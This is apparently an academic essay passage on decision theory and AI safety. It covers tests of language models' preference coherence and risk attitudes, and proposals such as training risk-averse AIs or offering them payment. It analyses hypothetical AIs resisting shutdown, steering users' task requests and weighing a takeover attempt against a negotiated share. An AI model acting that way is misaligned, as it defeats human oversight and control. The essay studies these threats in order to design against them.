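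One of von Widekind's games is a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 0. If everyone uses the same strategy, the best one is to cooperate with probability 2/3, which yields about 3.67 on average. Expected-utility maximizers will randomize this way only if they are indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Newcomers can then invade, because an indifferent agent may cooperate more often with them than with its own kind. An agent that violates Independence can strictly prefer the 2/3 mixture to either pure strategy, so newcomers can't change how often it cooperates. Von Widekind proved that if such preferences are allowed, every symmetric game with two players and two strategies has a stable outcome, whereas many of these games have none if all agents maximize expected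 utility.

This result does not extend to Buchak's cautious agents, because the model excludes preferences against randomizing. An agent with r(p) = p² assigns the same value, 0.25, to a sure 0.25 units of utility and to an even chance of 1 or 0. Tossing a coin to decide which of the two it gets is worth only 0.75² × 0.25 + 0.25² × 0.75 ≈ 0.19, so the agent prefers either option to the coin toss.

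The model's other assumptions only partly fit AI. AI systems may sometimes be able to inspect each other's code, but von Widekind concedes that if agents can't see each other's preferences, those that maximize their payoffs should do best. Developers also select systems for their performance on tasks, not through random encounters between them. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* objects to models of this kind because they artificially restrict agents to Nash equilibria. Still, the model shows that selection need not favor expected utility, even when success is measured by average payoff.

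### Coherence in language models

Language models provide some direct evidence about what training produces. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders and fitted a utility function to the answers. The more capable models were more decisive, and their choices fitted a utility function better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples contained a cycle, compared with 25% for random answers. The values that larger models placed on lotteries were also closer to the lotteries' expected utilities.

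They took decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but their prompt allowed only the answers "A" and "B". A model with a preferential gap still has to pick one, and may pick the same one every time. To find a gap, a researcher would have to improve one option slightly and see whether the model's answers change.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used improvements of this kind. They took 100 of the outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. Models then compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each. A model with coherent preferences should never choose an outcome less often after the outcome has improved. Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the seven-version series met this standard.

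| Model | Series with no reversal, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Reasoning usually helped, but the largest GPT-5.4 model was less coherent than the Mini model. When the models compared two versions of an outcome directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time, so confusion about which version is better does not fully explain the failures. If a model prefers outcome A to outcome B, and an improved version of A to A itself, but prefers B to the improved version, its preferences form a cycle that a dealer could exploit.

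The test is strict, since a single small dip counts as a failure. With 20 trials per comparison, a chooser whose true chance of picking a statement rose from 50% to 55% would still show a fall almost a third of the time. However, Ajayi and colleagues report that models mostly gave the same answer in nearly every trial, so such random variation probably doesn't explain most of the failures. The test can also be too easy to pass, because a model that ignores improvements in the outcomes altogether passes. Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its choices changed little as the outcomes improved.

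Consistency in probability estimates has a similar problem. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) measured how far a bettor could exploit models' stated probabilities. Larger models looked more coherent, but partly because they became confident whether or not there was anything to know. When a model's probabilities were adjusted afterward to make them coherent, accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on pairs of a statement and its negation but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs of paraphrases, which is consistent with Bales's argument that coherence can have drawbacks.

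In the English questions of *OptimismBench* (2026), Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 never committed the conjunction fallacy, which is rating two events together as more likely than one of them alone, though Sonnet occasionally did so in Japanese. But in about 30% of the English comparisons, their estimates moved the wrong way when a relevant factor became stronger.

### Tests of the axioms

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026, *Sparks of Rationality*) tested models on all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. For Completeness, they asked each question twice with the options in a different order, and counted a changed answer as a violation. For Transitivity, they looked for cycles among three options. For Continuity, they offered a choice between a certain $20 and a lottery paying either $30 or $10, raised the chance of $30 in steps of five percentage points, and checked whether the model switched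 only once. For Independence, they checked whether mixing a third lottery into both options reversed a preference. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often.

The Independence test provides little evidence against the rival theories, because models were told in the prompt to maximize their monetary gain. In one example, both options pay $10 with a 33% chance, and otherwise one pays $30 and the other $20. Anyone who prefers more money would choose the option that can pay $30, whatever their risk function. A model could pass by doing the arithmetic correctly and still have Allais's preferences when it isn't told what to maximize.

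In other tasks, Tak and colleagues gave the models no such goal. Qwen3-4B, a small model that reasons before answering, chose a gamble over a sure sum almost exactly when the gamble paid more on average. Its choices fitted nearly linear utility and undistorted probabilities, which corresponds to r(p) = p. But models never gambled when a prompt asked them to act as if they were even mildly afraid. Because one sentence can reverse a model's risk attitude, it is hard to describe that attitude as a property of the model.

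Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found a different result with twelve models, all of which were risk-averse. The models chose between investments and had to answer with a single token, so they could not write out any reasoning first. They nearly always satisfied Transitivity and Continuity, but adding an investment that was worse in every respect could change how strongly they preferred one of the original two over the other.

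Buchanan and Foster summarized each model's caution in one number, so we can't tell from it whether the caution comes from a utility curve or a risk function. One choice in their study is between an investment with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. If returns follow a bell curve, an agent with linear utility and r(p) = p² values these at about −0.6% and 0.7%, while a CARA agent with α = 0.04 per percentage point values them at 3% and 4%. Both choose the second investment. If all four figures double, the linear-utility agent's values also double and it still chooses the second investment, but the CARA agent now values the investments at 2% and −8% and switches to the first. A well-chosen pair of choices can therefore distinguish the theories, which a single choice can't do.

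The same is true of ambiguity. Tak and colleagues offered Qwen3-4B two bets with the same prize, one with a known 50% chance of winning and one with unknown odds, and it strongly favored the known odds. This looks like ambiguity aversion, but an expected-utility maximizer could make the same choice because it is indifferent or because it suspects a trick. Ellsberg's argument needs a pair of preferences that no single set of probabilities can explain. A researcher could also lower the prize on the known bet to see how much the model would give up to avoid ambiguity.

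*Revealed Rationality*, by the economist Isaiah Andrews, describes a joint test of beliefs and utilities. A model divides a budget between claims that pay $1 if it rains and claims that pay $1 if it stays dry. Suppose rain claims cost twice as much as dry claims, and the model buys more rain claims than dry ones. If it maximizes expected utility with a concave utility function, it must assign rain at least twice the probability of dry weather. If it also buys more dry claims than rain claims when dry claims cost twice as much, it must assign dry weather at least twice the probability of rain, so no probabilities fit both purchases. In August 2026 Andrews knew of no study that had applied such a test to language models. He adds that ambiguity aversion, which the test would count as a failure, might be desirable in a system that faces real uncertainty.

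Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, compared models' stated probabilities with their decisions in medical cases. The decisions contained information about the patient's condition that the stated probabilities left out, though the gap was small for the strongest models. Some ambiguity-averse agents meet the paper's standard of near-rational choice, so a model could meet it without being an expected-utility maximizer.

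### Noise, attitudes and sequences of offers

A model that breaks an axiom may follow a rival theory, or it may be an expected-utility maximizer that makes mistakes. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, measures such mistakes with a number α (unrelated to the α of a CARA agent). The probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(α × EU), where EU is the option's expected utility. An agent with α = 0 therefore chooses at random, and one with a very large α almost always chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Helzner tested two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on urn problems like Ellsberg's. He points out that the method can't detect ambiguity aversion, because it assumes that the agent is trying to maximize expected utility.

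Researchers can use the formula to recognize noise in Allais's two choices. If $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, the better option's expected utility is 0.09 higher in both choices, as Independence requires. With α = 10, the agent picks the better option about 71% of the time. It shows Allais's pattern, picking the sure million in one choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the other, in 0.71 × 0.29 ≈ 21% of runs. It shows the opposite pattern, picking the mixed lottery and the 11% chance of $1 million, equally often. An agent with a convex risk function and the same kind of noise would show Allais's pattern more often than its opposite. To test for this difference, researchers would have to give a model both choices many times, without telling it what to maximize.

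They would also have to vary the wording, because a stable reversal could come from how the two questions are phrased. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models each prompt 20 times and found that some families were far more sensitive to wording than others. Even a reversal that survives rewording need not violate Independence. Helzner notes that Levi's theory explains Allais's choices by giving up Completeness instead.

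Answers to separate questions can't establish whether a model is exploitable. A sophisticated risk-weighted agent could pass every test of Completeness and Transitivity and still pay in the ticket sequence, while a resolute agent with the same risk function would fail a test of Independence but pay nothing. To distinguish them, a researcher could describe the whole ticket sequence to a model and offer to cancel the exchange for $5,000. If the model declined, the researcher would announce a low ticket and offer the exchange. A sophisticated risk-weighted agent would pay, and a resolute one would refuse both offers. An expected-utility maximizer with the same utilities would decline to pay and then accept the exchange. A myopic risk-weighted agent would do the same, so the researcher would also have to ask the model before the draw which plan it preferred.

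## What a different decision theory would change about an AI's safety

If training and competition allow AI systems to depart from expected utility theory, designers could try to make a system safer by giving it a different decision rule. This could reduce only the danger that comes from the decision rule, and much of the danger comes from the AI's goals.

### How little the formula predicts

Bales's INFORMATIVENESS premise is that knowing an AI will maximize expected utility helps us predict what it will do. Bales rejects this premise using the example of an agent that pays a penny each time to exchange an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple. An observer can attribute consistent preferences to this agent, rather than the cyclic ones it seems to have, by saying that it prefers a banana to an apple at the first exchange, a carrot to a banana at the second,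 and an apple to a carrot at the third. An observer can even assign positive utility to whatever an agent does and zero to everything else, so any behavior can count as maximizing utility. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces this point to the AI researcher Rohin Shah, among others, and notes that it applies even to an "agent" that does nothing.

To predict what an AI will do, we therefore need assumptions about what it values and, Bales adds, about the probabilities it assigns. For example, more computers and a longer life will help an AI that values the total number of chess games it wins, but will help it much less if it values only winning its current game within the hour. Bales suggests that we might learn which utility functions are likely by studying current training methods, or by arguing that training favors simple ones. He also suspects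 that once we know this much, learning that the AI maximizes expected utility may tell us little more.

Refuting the coherence argument would not by itself remove an AI's reason to resist shutdown. Omohundro's chess robot resists because it can't win games while it is off. Suppose that if it stays on, it has a 90% chance of winning 100 more games and a 10% chance of winning none. With linear utility, an expected-utility maximizer values staying on at 90, and a risk-weighted agent with r(p) = p² values it at 81. A Gamma-maximin agent that thinks the chance of winning could be as low as 1% still values it at 1. All three prefer staying on to shutdown, which is worth 0, because they want more wins. None of these decision theories rules out that desire. A different theory can change how an AI treats gambles, such as an attempt to resist that might fail, and whether it has a preference between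 certain outcomes at all.

### Designs with gaps in their preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that designers have more options once they stop treating expected utility as the standard for a rational AI. People often haven't decided which of two careers or forms of society is better, and an AI with a complete ranking might steer them toward the one it ranks higher. Expected-utility maximizers with many different utility functions also tend to seek power and avoid shutdown. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would prefer a tool-like AI that does the task it is given and has no preference about which task that is.

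An AI with a separate reward function for each task can still have a reason to influence which task it is given. Suppose an assistant maximizes its total reward, earning 10 units for summarizing an article and 4 for fixing a difficult bug. It gains 6 units by persuading the user to ask for a summary instead of a fix. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the AI rank two outcomes only if they involve the same sequence of tasks. It would prefer a good summary to a bad one and a working fix to a broken one, but have a preferential gap between any summary and any fix. Making summaries slightly more rewarding would then give it no reason to change the user's request. The idea extends Thornley's proposal for agents that don't resist shutdown.

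A preferential gap allows the assistant to leave the user's request alone but doesn't require it to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say only that such an AI would have no reliable tendency to manipulate which tasks it gets. They accept that expected-utility maximizers might be made safe in other ways, that narrow systems may not need gaps, and that nobody yet knows how to build preferences with such gaps at scale. In December 2025, Alessio Benavoli and co-authors made the stronger claim that to assist people and accept shutdown, AI agents need both incomplete preferences and the ability to reason under uncertainty.

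### The share an AI would accept instead of taking over

A different attitude to gambles could matter most when an AI is deciding whether to attempt a takeover. Suppose a successful attempt would give it all the world's resources and a failed one would give it nothing. Humans offer it a guaranteed share if it doesn't try. Assume the AI's utility is linear in resources, with 1 for everything and 0 for nothing.

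An expected-utility maximizer values the attempt at its probability of success, p, so it accepts only a share larger than p. An agent with a risk function accepts only a share larger than r(p), and a Gamma-maximin agent accepts only a share larger than the lowest probability of success in its set.

| Decision rule | Chance of success, in the AI's view | Share the offer must exceed |
|---|---|---|
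| Expected utility | 50% | 50% |
| Expected utility | 99% | 99% |
| REU with r(p) = p² | 50% | 25% |
| REU with r(p) = p² | 99% | 98% |
| Gamma-maximin | 10% to 90% | 10% |

The risk function halves the share the AI demands when its attempt has a 50% chance of success, but it makes almost no difference when the AI is nearly sure to succeed, which is when humans would most need the AI to accept less. The Gamma-maximin agent accepts the smallest share only because it knows so little about its chances. If it gathered evidence and narrowed its estimate of those chances to between 85% and 90%, it would demand a share of more than 85%.

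These figures assume that the AI trusts the offer completely. Suppose instead that humans offer it 80% of everything, and it thinks the chance that they will keep their promise could be anything from 40% to 100%. It knows that a takeover has a 50% chance of success. An expected-utility maximizer that puts the chance of humans keeping their promise at 70% values the offer at 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and accepts. The Gamma-maximin agent values it at 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 and attempts the takeover. No offer could change its decision, since it values even a promise of everything at only 0.4.

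Worst-case reasoning favors the option whose odds the AI knows best, which isn't always the peaceful one. For example, an AI might have tested its own abilities thoroughly but have little evidence about whether a future government will honor an agreement.

### Caution from a utility function with a ceiling

Thornley and the philosopher William MacAskill wrote the Forethought proposal for training AI systems to have constant absolute risk aversion (CARA). They want a misaligned AI, one with goals its developers did not intend, to prefer a modest payment to a gamble on taking over. This caution comes from the shape of the AI's utility function, and the AI still maximizes expected utility.

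In Forethought's main example, the AI has the utility function u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is its wealth in dollars. It thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and would leave it with nothing if it failed, and that there is a 51% chance humans will pay what they promise. Utility can't exceed 1, so the rebellion's expected utility is at most 0.5, however much wealth success would bring. A promised payment of x dollars has an expected utility of 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), which exceeds 0.5 once x is above $393.18. Forethought rounds this to $394, or about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future money at 10% a year.

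With the same odds and linear utility, an expected-utility maximizer would demand 98% of everything, since 0.5/0.51 ≈ 0.98. Buchak's agent with r(p) = p² would demand 96%, since 0.5²/0.51² ≈ 0.96. The ceiling on utility lowers the share an agent demands far more than the risk function does.

Designers would have a lot of room for error. An AI with an α of 0.000001 instead of 0.01 would demand about $3.9 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which might still be worth paying for the work of a very capable system. But too much caution can lead an AI to steal. Suppose it could steal $10 with a 99% chance of success instead of cooperating for a 51% chance of $394. With α = 0.01, the AI cooperates, because stealing is worth 0.09 and cooperating 0.50. Raising α to 0.1 makes stealing worth 0.63 and cooperating 0.51, so the AI steals.

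The proposal fails if the AI thinks a successful takeover is more likely than payment, because no payment could then outweigh an enormous prize. An AI that was 99% sure of success would have to be even surer that humans would pay. If it were 99.5% sure of payment, about $530 would be enough. The difficulty with a CARA agent is earning its trust, since the payment can be small. For this reason, Forethought expects that deals with extremely powerful systems won't work, and hopes to make deals with earlier systems that could help align their successors.

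Forethought gives several reasons for preferring CARA to rank-dependent theories such as Buchak's. One is that CARA puts a ceiling on utility. Without a ceiling, some prize would always be big enough to make the AI rebel. Buchak's theory also allows a utility function with a ceiling, but that function makes an agent cautious about large prizes even without a risk function.

Another reason is that a CARA agent doesn't take more risks as it gets richer. An agent with linear utility and r(p) = p² doesn't either, if the extra wealth is certain, but its choices do depend on what other gambles it holds, which is why it refused one $2 bet but accepted a hundred. A CARA agent's choices aren't affected by other gambles it holds if they are independent of the one on offer, so a trainer can work out which choice to reward without knowing what else the AI owns or expects to receive.

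The remaining reason is that CARA preferences are likely to last. A CARA agent satisfies all four axioms, so the usual money pumps don't work on it, and arguments about long runs and many copies give it no reason to change either. Here Forethought uses the coherence argument to choose a design. The proposal depends only on the claim that an agent that maximizes expected utility can avoid dominated plans. Thornley denies the converse, that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid them. Being able to avoid dominated plans gives a CARA agent a real advantage over a risk-weighted agent that satisfies separability, but a smaller one over an agent that carries out whole plans, which can also escape exploitation.

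### Training on small gambles

Developers can't safely train an AI on real chances to take over the world, so they have to train it on small gambles and hope that its caution carries over to large ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested whether it does by training a small model, Qwen3-8B, on gambles with prizes of up to $100 and then giving it hypothetical choices with astronomically large prizes. One option, "Cooperate", offered a better chance of a smaller prize, and another, "Rebel", offered a worse chance of an enormous one.

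| Method | Rate of choosing "Cooperate" at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| No training | 2% |
| Activation steering (altering the model's internal activity as it runs) | 39% |
| Direct preference optimization (training on pairs of better and worse answers) | 52% |
| Supervised fine-tuning (training on worked answers) | about 70% |
| Tie training (the same, with some exactly tied options) | about 70% |

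The caution only partly carried over across 98 orders of magnitude. Even the best models chose "Rebel" about a third of the time, which is far too often for a safeguard. The choices were also easier than real ones would be, because the prompts stated every probability and the model faced no consequences for choosing badly.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to teach risk aversion without training models on the test's format, a menu of gambles with stated probabilities. They wrote short descriptions of a character that is risk-averse about its own resources, some with worked examples of gambles, and trained four models to answer open-ended questions as if they had the description in front of them. Descriptions of the model's character worked better than rules for particular situations. When the researchers changed the test's format,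 for example by replacing numbers with words such as "likely", the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on gambles. On the two Gemma models, training on gambles did as well or better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious, and turned down every favorable gamble in a test of how well its caution was calibrated.

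All four models also came to prefer immediate rewards more strongly. That could undermine the proposal, which relies partly on promises of later payment. Forethought suggests, for example, that humans might pay for AI safety research only once they can judge whether it was good. If payment were delayed by five years, an AI that discounts at 10% a year would demand $633 instead of the $394, and an AI that cares less about the future would demand more.

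Forethought also describes a way to train caution with ordinary reinforcement learning. The trainer would pay the AI real money, in amounts chosen so that each point of reward adds the same amount to its CARA utility. With α = 0.01 and 0.1 units of utility per point, the first point brings $10.54, the second $11.78 and the ninth $69.31. The behavior that earns the most points on average then also has the highest expected CARA utility, even if the trainer doesn't know what probabilities the AI assigns. But an AI that cared only about points and ignored the money would behave the same way, so good results in training wouldn't show that the AI had learned the intended caution.

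### Caution about catastrophes

A CARA agent gives enormous weight to large losses. Forethought imagines an AI that wants blue paperclips to exist and red ones not to, with α = 0.01 per paperclip. For this AI, 2,000 red paperclips have a utility of about −485 million, while no number of blue ones can have a utility above 1. The AI would therefore turn down a near-certainty of unlimited blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones.

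Forethought argues that such an AI would not necessarily take over to prevent catastrophes, because it would care almost as much about making a catastrophe slightly less bad. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe in which 2,000 red paperclips appear, unless the AI is in control. If the AI rebels, with a 50% chance of success, the chance of catastrophe falls to 10%. If it cooperates, the chance of catastrophe stays at 20%, but the AI has a 51% chance of being paid enough to buy 394 blue paperclips. The chance of a catastrophe with no blue paperclips to offset it is then 9.8%, which is lower than the 10% from rebelling, so the AI cooperates.

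This reply depends on the AI being able to spend its payment if a catastrophe happens. If it is 90% confident that it can, it will follow instructions that make a catastrophe up to about ten times as likely. It would refuse instructions that increased a very small risk a thousandfold, unless it were more than 99.9% confident. Forethought concedes that an AI that was risk-averse about human welfare might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a worse fate. It therefore advises companies not to combine CARA with the goal of maximizing welfare, and to train AI systems to follow instructions within limits instead. Keeping risk aversion about money from spreading to welfare may be difficult, since Dhoot and colleagues found that a model's caution about its own money carried over, though weakly, to choices about saving lives.

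Pettigrew has argued for a similar conclusion in ethics, that under Buchak's theory the best choice may be to hasten human extinction. Many people who want to protect humanity's long-term future reason that a long happy future is much more likely than a long miserable one, so preventing extinction does good on average. Pettigrew keeps their view of what is valuable but replaces expected utility with a risk-averse rule.

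Suppose a happy future has utility 1, a miserable one −1 and extinction 0. There is a 1% chance of the happy future and a 0.01% chance of the miserable one, and otherwise humanity goes extinct. The expected utility is 0.0099, so an expected-utility maximizer would prefer these chances to certain extinction. An agent with r(p) = p² gives the happy future a weight of 0.01² = 0.0001 and the miserable one a weight of 1 − 0.9999² ≈ 0.0002. The total is about −0.0001, so this agent would rather make extinction certain, even though the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one.

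The conclusion depends on the odds. If the happy future had a 99% chance and the miserable one 1%, the same agent would value survival at 0.96 and protect it. Critics object to Buchak's theory because most people would think it insane to destroy the world to avoid a tiny risk of a terrible future. Pettigrew answers that expected utility theory also has strange implications about the distant future, such as letting a million people die to make a billion-year future very slightly more likely. For an AI's designer, though, wrongly causing extinction is the more serious mistake, because it can't be reversed.

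### Whose attitude to risk an AI should have

Pettigrew also thinks that someone making a moral choice should consider the risk attitudes of the people it affects. AI agents that act for individual users raise the same issue on a smaller scale. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán 2024) gives the example of Nate and Kate, who are each planning a dinner. Both have a 50% chance of getting into an exciting new restaurant that doesn't take reservations, and both could book a mediocre one instead. Both value the new restaurant more than twice as much as the mediocre one. Nate takes the chance and Kate makes the booking. If the restaurants are worth 10 and 4, Nate chooses as an expected-utility maximizer would, since the chance is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, which is more than 4. Kate's choice fits r(p) = p², which values the chance at 2.5. An assistant given only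 their utilities and probabilities would make the wrong plan for one of them.

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two models for such assistants. A *proxy agent* represents its user and copies the user's attitude to risk. An *off-the-shelf tool* has an attitude to risk that its developers set or tightly limit, so that a reckless user can't make it reckless. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare the choice between these models to the different rules for human agents. A personal assistant can settle most matters with the client, but a lawyer also has to follow the standards of the profession.

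Later studies show that developers can adjust these attitudes, though not yet reliably. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) trained language models to follow chosen utility functions, including CARA functions with different values of α. Liu, Tang and colleagues found in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* that models made reasonable choices for people with different attitudes to risk in simple situations, but did worse in complex ones. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single model whose caution a user can adjust without retraining. The paper also describes an earlier method, which trains a model to improve its average result among the worst cases. That objective is a form of Buchak's rule, with a risk function that stays at zero until a result is nearly certain and then rises in a straight line to 1.

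Ordinary safety training may already determine this choice for users. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 models and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty made them more risk-averse. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score reduced its willingness to take risks by 2% to 8%, and prompts did not remove the added caution. Such an assistant might suit Kate, but it would be more cautious than Nate is.

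An AI could in principle be risk-averse about its own money and still take risks with Nate's dinner on his behalf. Forethought compares this to a hedge fund whose traders are risk-averse about their own wealth but receive bonuses designed to make them take risks with the fund's money.
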